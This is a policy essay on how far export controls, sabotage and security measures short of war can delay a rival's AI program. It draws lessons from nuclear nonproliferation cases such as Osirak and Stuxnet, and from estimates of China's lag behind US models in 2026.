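# What slowing a rival's AI program buys without stopping it

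## What does it mean to slow a rival's AI program without stopping it?

States that fear a rival's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) can hinder its program with sub-war measures, which are actions short of open armed attack. They can refuse to sell the rival advanced computer chips, disrupt its data centers with covert cyberattacks, or protect their own research from its spies. The United States has applied such measures to China since October 2022, when it began restricting exports of advanced AI chips. A common objection is that these measures only delay a determined rival. If so, their value depends on how long the delay lasts and what a government does with the time.

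Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, though definitions differ. Some analysts believe that the first country to develop AGI could dominate the world, because AI that speeds up AI research might turn a small lead into a very large one (described in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Others expect much less. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, AGI would bring a state power only if the state found valuable tasks that AGI did cheaply enough. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that AGI would give anyone much leverage over a country with nuclear weapons.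 But governments act on what they believe about AGI, and Karl Mueller, in the same volume, thinks those beliefs matter more for the risk of conflict than the actual rate of progress.

### The parts of a program and the measures that act on them

A frontier AI program tries to build the most advanced models anyone can build, and it needs compute, researchers, algorithms, data and money. Compute means the chips and data centers that train and run the models, or the amount of calculation they perform. In training, engineers pass huge amounts of data through the chips while an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished model is a file of those weights, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run it.

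Most of the American effort goes into limiting China's compute, since chips are physical goods and only a few companies can make the best ones. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Even before the latest rules, exporters also needed a US license to ship advanced chips to any of about 40 countries, or to a company headquartered in China wherever the chips were going, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

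A second kind of control covers the machines that make chips. A country that cannot buy the best chips will try to make its own, but it may have to buy the equipment abroad. The Netherlands and Japan export such equipment, so a rival can get around American controls unless those governments impose similar ones. ETV Bharat mentions a Senate proposal to compel both allies to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

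Chinese companies can also rent access to chips they are not allowed to buy, and data centers in Southeast Asia have increasingly rented computing capacity to Chinese customers since 2022. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this, due to take effect three days later. Exporters will need a license for chips they know will go to a data center offering Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. Legal 500 gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which works out at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, an older model. The rule also requires licenses for advanced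 chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Officials will decide applications for large data centers case by case, so the rule is not a flat ban.

Covert sabotage can reach several parts of an AI program at once, such as a training run, its data and the data center's power supply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for dominance through AI. They compare the covert methods with Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. The line between such sabotage and an act of war is hard to draw. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability), ranks the options by severity, from cyberattacks to unattributed sabotage (such as hiring criminals to cut cables), the assassination of researchers,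 and finally missiles and nuclear weapons. Missile strikes are plainly armed attacks. With the less severe options, much depends on whether the victim can identify the attacker and how it chooses to interpret the act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, read the 2018 US nuclear posture review as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so an attacker cannot decide alone that its act falls short of war.

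Security against theft differs from all of these measures because it takes away nothing the rival already has. Guarding a model's weights, and the methods that produced them, makes the rival do the work itself instead of copying it. Wildeford and Delaney judged, when they wrote, that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Security is also probably the least provocative measure. Mueller points out, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that protecting one's own AI industry mostly does little to threaten anyone else, though heavy security can slow the work of the people it protects.

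A government can also forbid its investors to fund the rival's AI companies, forbid its engineers to work for them, or keep the rival's students and scientists out of its laboratories. CNAS advises Washington more generally to make sure American resources and technology do not aid China's AI development. Limits on talent can backfire, because a researcher whom one country turns away may go to work for the other.

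### Who slows whom

For now the United States does most of the slowing and China is the target. American leaders say so fairly openly. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". CNAS goes further, advising American policymakers to rehearse, in a scenario exercise, when and how Washington might step in to keep China from getting AGI.

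A state that is behind may have its own reasons to slow the leader. Delaney considers a scenario in which China attacks American AI projects because it fears what a United States with superintelligence would do to it. He counts the attacks as successful if they delay American development by at least six months. His rough guess is a 25 percent chance that all three of these things happen: China comes to have this fear, its attacks succeed, and the United States then backs down. Mueller thinks Beijing could prefer to follow closely behind and copy rather than attack, and a country that relies on the leader's discoveries has little to gain from interrupting them.

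### Delay, denial and lag

Delay makes a rival reach a capability later, while denial keeps it from ever getting there. Delays also differ from one another. Suppose two countries are working toward the same three milestones, which the leader reaches in January of 2027, 2028 and 2029. The rival moves at the same pace but six months behind, which is about where Wildeford and Delaney put China in 2025. Its lag, the time since the leader first reached the rival's current capability, stays at six months.

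Suppose the leader interferes in January 2027. It might sabotage the rival's program once and set it back six months. Or it might impose chip controls that slow the rival to two-thirds of its previous pace, so that a year's progress takes 18 months.

| Milestone | Leader | Rival, left alone | Rival after the sabotage | Rival under the chip control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | January 2027 | July 2027 (lag 6 months) | January 2028 (lag 12) | October 2027 (lag 9) |
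| Second | January 2028 | July 2028 (lag 6) | January 2029 (lag 12) | April 2029 (lag 15) |
| Third | January 2029 | July 2029 (lag 6) | January 2030 (lag 12) | October 2030 (lag 21) |

The sabotage is a one-off setback, which moves the rival's progress back once and leaves its later pace unchanged. The lag jumps to a year and then stops growing. The control produces a slower pace, a lasting cut in the rival's rate of progress, so the lag keeps growing for as long as the cut lasts. The sabotage looks like the better policy at the first milestone, but no longer does by the second. In practice, repeated sabotage can add up to a slower pace, and a chip control that the rival learns to evade after a year has the effect of a one-off setback.

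The table also leaves out the rival's response. Suppose the sabotage alarms the rival's government into spending much more, and the extra money saves two months. The net delay, which is the delay a measure causes minus the time the rival saves by responding to it, is then four months instead of six. A large enough response could in principle make the net delay negative.

Measuring a lag in months is convenient but doesn't show how much the lag matters. A commenter defending *Superintelligence Strategy* under Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that if AI development accelerates, a small gap in time may still be a large gap in capability. When progress is slow, by contrast, a six-month lag might mean a somewhat worse chatbot.

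### Preventive war and the commitment problem

The alternative to such measures is preventive war, which a state starts to stop a future shift of power because it expects to be weaker later and prefers to fight now. Pre-emption is the attempt to strike first when an enemy's attack seems imminent. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that pre-emptive war may be legal while preventive war usually is not. He also uses a looser term, "preventive attack", which includes cyberattacks and sabotage against a rival's AI program. Covert sabotage can therefore be a preventive attack in his sense and still fall short of war.

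A state may fight over power that its rival does not yet have because a rising rival cannot bind itself not to use that power later. This is called the commitment problem. War harms both sides, so there should be some bargain that both would prefer, but it may not hold. A weaker state that is catching up with a strong one can promise to leave the other's vital interests alone, and it may be sincere. But once it is strong, nobody can hold it to the promise, and the other state can see this in advance.

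The rising state in AI may be the one already ahead, if AGI would add greatly to its power. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage, because the ordinary pressures of international politics would no longer work on it. He considers building American AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but suspects that the United States would not want to restrict itself that much. Rendall and colleagues allow that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments, but that help would not be available to a government deciding what to do before AGI exists.

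### The delay-only argument

The case that sub-war measures can delay and never deny is strongest in something like this form:

1. Every input to a frontier AI program has a substitute. Given time, a large and rich state can make what it lacks at home, get it through a third country, steal it, or learn to need less of it.
2. A sub-war measure removes or withholds particular inputs. It leaves the rival its government, industry and scientists, and so the means to find substitutes.
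3. A determined rival will go on paying for substitutes for as long as it lacks the capability.
4. The state doing the hindering cannot add measures until no substitute remains, because at some point the additions amount to war.
5. Therefore sub-war measures change when a determined rival reaches a given capability, and never whether it does.

Part of the support for the first two premises comes from Wildeford and Delaney, who observe that a country can rebuild destroyed data centers and move training elsewhere. But this applies to missile strikes as well as to hacking, so it does not show that war would work better.

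The third premise depends heavily on the word "determined". If any state that gives up is counted as never having been determined, the premise is true by definition and doesn't help a government judge the rival it actually faces. The government needs separate evidence that its rival is determined, and for China that evidence is mixed. CNAS find that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and Rendall and colleagues do not think China yet appears bent on a race to superintelligence. The premise also depends on how long "given time" means. If the substitutes take thirty years to find, few governments would care that the rival had only been delayed.

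The conclusion also concerns only a given capability. A rival can reach every capability on the list while falling further behind, as the rival under the chip control does in the table. Someone could therefore accept all five steps and still think the controls are well worth having.

### What the time might be worth

A delay might give the leader three things. The first is a lasting lead, if it can use the extra months to do something that keeps it ahead after the measures have stopped working. The second is time for safety work, the research meant to keep powerful AI doing what people intend. Rendall and colleagues count the loss of human control over AI among the main dangers of a race, and a leader with a year in hand could in principle slow down and test its systems properly. It could also use the year to race further ahead, in which case the delay would not improve safety. The third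 is bargaining leverage, because a government can offer to relax controls that hurt its rival or threaten to tighten them. Such controls can also get in the way of a deal. During a reported quarrel in Washington over late restrictions on a company suspected of diverting chips to China, President Trump suggested, according to ETV Bharat, that his commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

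However, a temporary lead could raise the risk of war as it shrinks, because the commitment problem can tempt a state that expects to lose its advantage into attacking preventively. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think such a war is unlikely. But they consider a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than a war to prevent one, and a successful policy of delay could leave the state that pursued it with a monopoly to defend.

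## Why would a determined rival recover from measures short of war?

The delay-only argument assumes that a large, rich state can replace whatever a measure short of war takes away, or learn to do without it. Nuclear programs are the best test of this assumption, because governments have tried for decades to hold them back with export controls, sabotage and occasionally bombs, and some of the people who ran the programs have since described how they coped. A program can make the missing input at home, pool what it has left in a single project, find a method that needs less of the input, or obtain it through theft and smuggling. An attack may also leave the program with more money and people than before, by convincing its government that the program matters.

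### Making the missing input at home

The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is producing the explosive material, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008). A state can make plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235 far above the 0.7 percent that occurs in nature. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Exporting countries have long restricted sales of centrifuges and their parts.

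In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp argues that these restrictions cannot stop a state that wants centrifuges. He thinks nearly any country can build the basic 1960s model without foreign help or materials that export controls could catch. Part of his evidence is the history of about twenty national programs. Thirteen of them needed no outside help, according to Jenkins's summary of the article, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. Jenkins is a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Kemp explains, in a quotation in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), that the technology for making nuclear weapons has stood still while the abilities of ordinary states have grown.

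According to Jenkins, Kemp credits the controls with forcing states to develop the technology themselves, spend time fixing the problems that come up, and sometimes settle for poorer machines. This claim about delay fits the argument that controls slow a program without stopping it.

But the states that most wanted weapons often could not make centrifuges without help. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea lacked the ability and turned to illicit or questionable purchases abroad, according to *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*. Some countries that did develop the technology independently, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. Kemp could answer that buying was merely quicker. But he concedes, in an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, that their own politics and bureaucracies seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses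 worse. China, with its large chip and AI industries, is much more like Sweden than Libya in this respect.

Kemp's argument applies only partly to AI because it depends on a fixed target. A centrifuge from the 1960s can still make material for a bomb. If Chinese companies learn to make the best AI chip of five years ago, they gain whatever that chip made possible, but by then the leader is using a better one. The centrifuge record therefore supports the claim that a capable rival eventually reaches a given capability, but it is little evidence of whether the rival's lag grows or shrinks in the meantime.

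### Pooling, economizing and stealing

Iraq pursued several routes to a bomb in the 1980s, then narrowed them down. It began a secret plutonium reactor project in 1985 and, by at least one account, essentially abandoned it in 1988 because it competed with uranium enrichment for resources. Within enrichment, Iraq came to focus mainly on centrifuges. A government short of AI chips could likewise concentrate its resources. If five companies hold equal shares of a country's chips, putting all the chips into one project gives it five times the compute any one company had, though the government would have to take the chips off all their other work. The government can pool them only once, so if a control keeps slowing the growth of the chip supply, the rival catches up somewhat and then its lag starts to grow again.

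Finding a more efficient method can matter more. The first American plant to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Kemp contrasts that plant with a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The centrifuge plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and a few dozen technicians and a handful of engineers could build it. The comparison exaggerates somewhat, since the builders of Oak Ridge wanted far more than one bomb a year. Still, a 1945 plan to prevent proliferation by watching for enormous power plants would have been badly out of date by the 1960s. The equivalent for AI would be an algorithm that trains an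 equally good model with much less compute. Such an algorithm would more reliably help the rival reach a given capability than help it catch up, because the leader could use the algorithm too, on more chips.

Pakistan's centrifuge program began with stolen designs. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch contractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, got access to classified centrifuge designs in 1974. Investigators now believe he had information on several models before he left for Pakistan in 1975, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. The technology then spread from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea, as Wood and colleagues recount. Smugglers use fairly standard techniques to move the equipment itself. One, described in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, is to make false statements about who will use the goods, sometimes with the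 help of a company in a third country, and it also works for chips.

Stolen model weights are more immediately useful than a stolen centrifuge design, which still requires a great deal of manufacturing, but the thief needs compute to run them. Delaney raises the possibility that China's shortage of compute would keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. Tight chip controls may therefore make stolen weights less useful, and good security may make chip controls last longer. A rival can get around either measure more easily when a government uses it alone.

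### Iraq after Osirak

Israel first tried covert methods against Iraq's nuclear program. According to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005), Israeli agents filed a false laser patent to mislead Arab researchers, damaged two reactor cores with explosives in France in April 1979, and may have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq. Israel still thought it necessary to bomb the French-supplied reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, and eight F-16s destroyed it on June 7, 1981, before it had started operating.

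Israel's 1981 air raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor went beyond measures short of war, but it did roughly the same damage to Iraq's nuclear program as very successful sabotage would have. It destroyed an important facility and left the government, nearly all the scientists and the oil money intact. A state that can recover from that should be able to recover from less complete damage. The raid is a poorer guide to how sabotage affects a government's motives, since a public bombing humiliates a leader in a way that an unexplained equipment failure may not.

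Admirers of the raid make large claims for it. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said it delayed Iraq's program by up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, argued more modestly that it delayed Iraq just long enough that it had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, after which Saddam Hussein never had another chance. Jeremy Tamsett argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to give up on plutonium and enrich uranium instead, which proved too difficult to finish in time.

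Reiter thinks the Osirak reactor would not have produced a bomb anyway. The CIA estimated that it would make about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8, and even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5. To divert enough for one weapon, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times while French technicians worked on site. France also supplied the fuel and could have cut it off. In 1991 Iraq still had not solved several design problems that would have delayed a weapon made with either plutonium or uranium.

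Iraq's nuclear program grew after the raid. Saddam freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had jailed in 1979, and put him back to work. Reiter puts the program at 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack and 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work continued elsewhere. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, and the former inspector David Albright later estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two by 1995.

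Drawing on newer Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, much as Tamsett thought, but also triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. Despite gross inefficiency, that program had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapon a decade later. According to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, she saw Iraq's nuclear effort before the attack as basically adrift, with inconsistent political backing.

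Whether the raid, on balance, delayed or hastened an Iraqi bomb depends largely on what Iraq intended before 1981. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, which would mean that Israel interrupted a real, though inefficient, weapons program. But that report comes from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist, and Reiter notes that several people who knew the program dispute Hamza's reliability. Braut-Hegghammer's version seems better supported. It implies that the raid may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer, although Iraq was also fighting Iran for most of the decade and might have expanded the program for that reason alone. I would not put much weight on any figure in years, especially Barak's.

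### Stuxnet and Iranian enrichment

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, is a closer match for the sabotage that states might use against AI. It infected the industrial controllers at the Natanz enrichment plant and changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of the plant's nearly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

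Estimates of the time lost vary widely. David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the setback at 18 months to two years, and that other experts doubted this because Iranian enrichment had steadily recovered. Ivanka Barzashka, in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013, found the evidence of damage inconclusive and suggested that the worm may even have benefited Iran on balance. Much of the disagreement is about what Iran would have done without the attack. If it was about to expand quickly, then it lost a lot in a year when the number of working machines barely changed. But if its own engineering troubles would have held it back anyway, the worm caused less of the delay.

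Even on the officials' estimate, Stuxnet was a one-off setback. Iran had spare centrifuges and could make more, and once engineers had found the worm, they could remove it and look for others. Fifteen years later, Israel and the United States openly bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

### Programs that ended under pressure

One objection is that many nuclear programs did stop. Jenkins counts nine states that are known or suspected to have worked secretly on nuclear weapons after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All but Iraq and Syria gave up well short of a weapon, either on their own or because others persuaded them. The count makes the treaty look slightly more effective than it was, because it leaves out India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined and built bombs. It apparently also leaves out North Korea, which joined in 1985, worked on a bomb while a member and announced its withdrawal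 in 2003. Even so, seven abandoned efforts are hard to reconcile with the idea that states keep going until they succeed.

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began exploring nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. He arranged to buy a plant from France that could have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's nuclear power industry and cast doubt on the wider alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. After Park's assassination in 1979, his successor, Chun Doo-hwan, who wanted American backing, ended what remained of the weapons work.

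Taiwan's program took longer to end. It began after China tested a bomb in 1964. Taiwan stopped sensitive work under American pressure in the 1970s but later resumed some of it. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States, which used his information to get Taiwan's research reactor shut down. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month. In both countries, the earlier interruptions delayed the program long enough for a change of leader to help end it.

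Libya had bought centrifuge equipment from Khan's network, and in October 2003 a ship carrying more of it was intercepted. Two months later, after years of sanctions and months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that he was giving up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs. The loss of the cargo can't have been decisive by itself, since the network had already delivered a good deal, but it showed him that the program was no longer secret. Libya was also making very slow progress. A government with little to show for years of work may be more willing to trade its program away, so delay can help end a program.

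Kemp explains such restraint partly by many states' economic and security ties to the United States. South Korea and Taiwan relied on American protection, so Washington could threaten to withdraw something they valued more than the bomb. It has nothing comparable to withdraw from China. Kemp also points out that most states able to make nuclear weapons have been content to keep that ability in reserve. A similar halfway point is harder to find in AI, because a country with the data centers to train the most advanced models would have to leave some of that capacity unused, and its companies would have strong commercial reasons to object.

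### Renewing the delay

The measures might be renewed each time they wear off, even against a rival that never loses interest. If another setback followed every recovery, the rival might never reach its goal, even though no single measure would have stopped it permanently.

The best-known version for AI is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. It is named after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Under MAIM, each great power watches the others' AI projects and threatens to sabotage any that looks like a bid for dominance. If each side believes the threats, none makes the bid, and nobody has to carry out the sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents this as a standoff that may soon exist between the major powers and that governments could make more stable, and it does not recommend attacking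 anyone.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that disruption would be justified if a large number of AI systems were designing the next generation of AI with full autonomy. They think the threat of disruption is believable because data centers for frontier AI are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and protecting all this would take time that a competitor could otherwise spend on research.

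The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues object that a state which gives up its program to avoid sabotage loses about as much as the sabotage would have destroyed, so it might as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats are useful even against a rival that will race no matter what, because it must spend resources on protection and may avoid the most provocative methods. If it ignores every warning, other states will have ample evidence of its intentions and could then consider "sober next steps". I take these to include open attack. If so, they mostly concede that measures short of war would slow a fully determined rival but not stop it. The objection is weaker against a rival with something else to lose, because attacks can be designed to do it more harm than losing the program would.

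Other critics doubt that the saboteur would act in time. David Abecassis worries that automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years. Delaney suggests that a state could get around the threat more slowly, by expanding its compute and training runs in steps so small that no single one seems worth a confrontation. It could also spread its training over many sites or move it into hardened underground ones. But he notes that compute is currently very centralized and that hardening it would take a lot of time and money.

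It is also unclear how long such a standoff could last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability requires each side to be able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it, and suggests that states could improve both abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects the arrangement to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. This seems right to me unless inspection improves at least as fast, since a project that needs fewer chips is easier to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. They are therefore arguing for a long delay, which could be very valuable, but permanent restraint would still require a later agreement.

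If threats fail, the leader could keep attacking. *Mowing the grass* (Gibilisco 2023) models this pattern for a government and a terrorist group. In each period, the group decides whether to build up its capacity for violence. The government sees what the group has done and decides whether to destroy that capacity, at some loss to itself. Any capacity it doesn't destroy persists. The game has no final period, so the group can always rebuild.

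Three patterns can sustain themselves when attacking and rebuilding are both expensive enough. In the first, the government would always attack a strong group, so the group never builds. In the second, the group always builds, and the government never attacks because attacks would bring too little quiet. In the third, the cycle that gives the article its title, the group sometimes rebuilds and the government sometimes attacks, and neither can predict exactly when the other will act. Repeatedly weakening a rival can therefore amount to permanent denial, but the same model also allows for a rival that recovers every time and one that nobody tries to stop.

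Within the cycle, making it more expensive to rebuild leads to fewer attacks and longer periods in which the group is strong. The cycle continues only if the group is indifferent about rebuilding, which means the benefit it expects must equal the cost. Suppose, as a much simplified example, that capacity is worth 1 unit a year, rebuilding costs 5, and later years count as much as this one. The group is then indifferent if it expects to keep its capacity for five years, so attacks must come about once in five years. If rebuilding costs 10, attacks must come about once in ten years. A chip control that raised the price of recovery might have this effect on a campaign of sabotage, although it might also lead to the pattern where the rival doesn't build at all.

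I am cautious about applying this to the United States and China. Gibilisco fitted his model to rocket fire from Gaza, where Israel's attacks were military operations against a far weaker opponent. China could retaliate in kind. It would also learn from each attack, as Iraq, Iran and North Korea did when they dispersed and concealed their nuclear facilities after Osirak, so a second attack would be harder than the first. Even if an attack destroyed a data center, its engineers would still know how they trained the last model.

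### The weakest premise

The premise most open to doubt is that a determined rival will keep pursuing substitutes until it has the capability. The governments of South Korea, Taiwan and Libya all wanted a nuclear bomb and made considerable efforts to get one, but stopped. The nuclear record does give decent support to the claim that a capable state can find substitutes when the capability it seeks doesn't change, and both Iraq and Iran kept the people and institutions they needed to recover. The hope that sabotage can be renewed indefinitely is so far mostly theoretical.

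China is a harder case than any of those three, because it does not depend on the United States for protection and would gain much more than a weapon from advanced AI. But its government may care less about AGI than its rivals fear. If so, the choice of measure matters a good deal, because the wrong one could make China more determined. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the bombing of Osirak had that effect on Iraq, whose nuclear program had been drifting.

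## How long a delay can such measures impose on an AI program?

The best Chinese models of 2026 are roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the test. The delay caused by American chip controls is a separate quantity, which is how much later China reaches a capability than it would have without them. Without the controls, China might still be behind, since American companies spend far more on AI, or it might by now be level or ahead. Nobody can observe when China would have reached a capability without the controls, so any estimate of the delay involves a guess.

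### How far behind are Chinese models?

Analysts usually measure a lag by matching a new model with an older one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), for example, uses an index that combines several hard tests. It takes a new open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), finds the first proprietary model that scored at least as high, and counts the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), scored 51 in June 2026. That matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best proprietary model scored 60.

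Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in its previous measurement in October 2025. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, for cyber tasks only.

But "open-weight" and "Chinese" are different categories. Epoch's table includes open-weight models from OpenAI and Google, and Alibaba has not released the weights of some of its Qwen models. If an American company released the weights of a very strong model, the open-weight lag would shrink even if nothing changed in China. In practice, the strongest open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, so four months is a reasonable but rough first guess at China's lag.

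The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) measured the Chinese lag directly and found a larger one. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from school testing. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to the record of which models solved which tasks. It then draws one trend line of ability over time through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines.

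DeepSeek's own results make V4 look only about two months behind, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, V4 scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and can choose which results to publish. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results. It also ran V4 on chips it rented, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that a faulty installation wasn't lowering the results. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, but its estimate seems to me more trustworthy than DeepSeek's.

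Later evidence also mostly points to a substantial gap. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the July flagship of the Beijing company Moonshot in a simulated attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) put China's best models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests.

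| Published | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier (CAISI) | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and proprietary models (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber tasks only (UK AI Security Institute) | 4–7 months |
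| December 2026 | Best Chinese and best American models (80,000 Hours) | about 6.5 months |

The table can't be read as a trend, because nearly every row uses different tests. It omits one prominent estimate that isn't in months. Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that Chinese models were 3 percent behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. A percentage gap on one test is weak evidence of how far behind a country is in time, particularly if the leading models have little room left to improve on that test. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown China behind over the past year, while commentators have kept announcing that it is catching up.

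### The controls since 2022, and how they leaked

The first controls, in October 2022, covered advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Over the next two years the Biden administration changed the performance thresholds, restricted more chipmaking tools and blacklisted companies across China's chip supply chain, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts. It also wrote a worldwide licensing scheme to keep chips from reaching China through third countries, but the Trump administration withdrew the scheme in May 2025.

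Nvidia kept designing chips to fit under the limits. One of these, the H20, was weaker than Nvidia's best chips but good at inference (running a trained model). Washington banned it in April 2025, then let sales resume after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The US commerce secretary said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Beijing took offence and told its companies not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. In 2026, Washington approved sales of the stronger H200 in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. Analysts in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) think this decision threatens a key American advantage.

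American policy has never been steady enough for anyone to measure its effect. For part of the period, Beijing was also restricting Chinese access to American chips, and the resulting shortage can't reasonably be credited to American policy.

The controls also had at least three gaps. Smugglers brought chips into China, and Phenomenal World mentions a black market worth $1 billion. A US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Chinese companies also legally rented chips abroad. By one estimate mentioned earlier, these rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

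The third leak is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation. It attributed them to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Reuters in The Business Times, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

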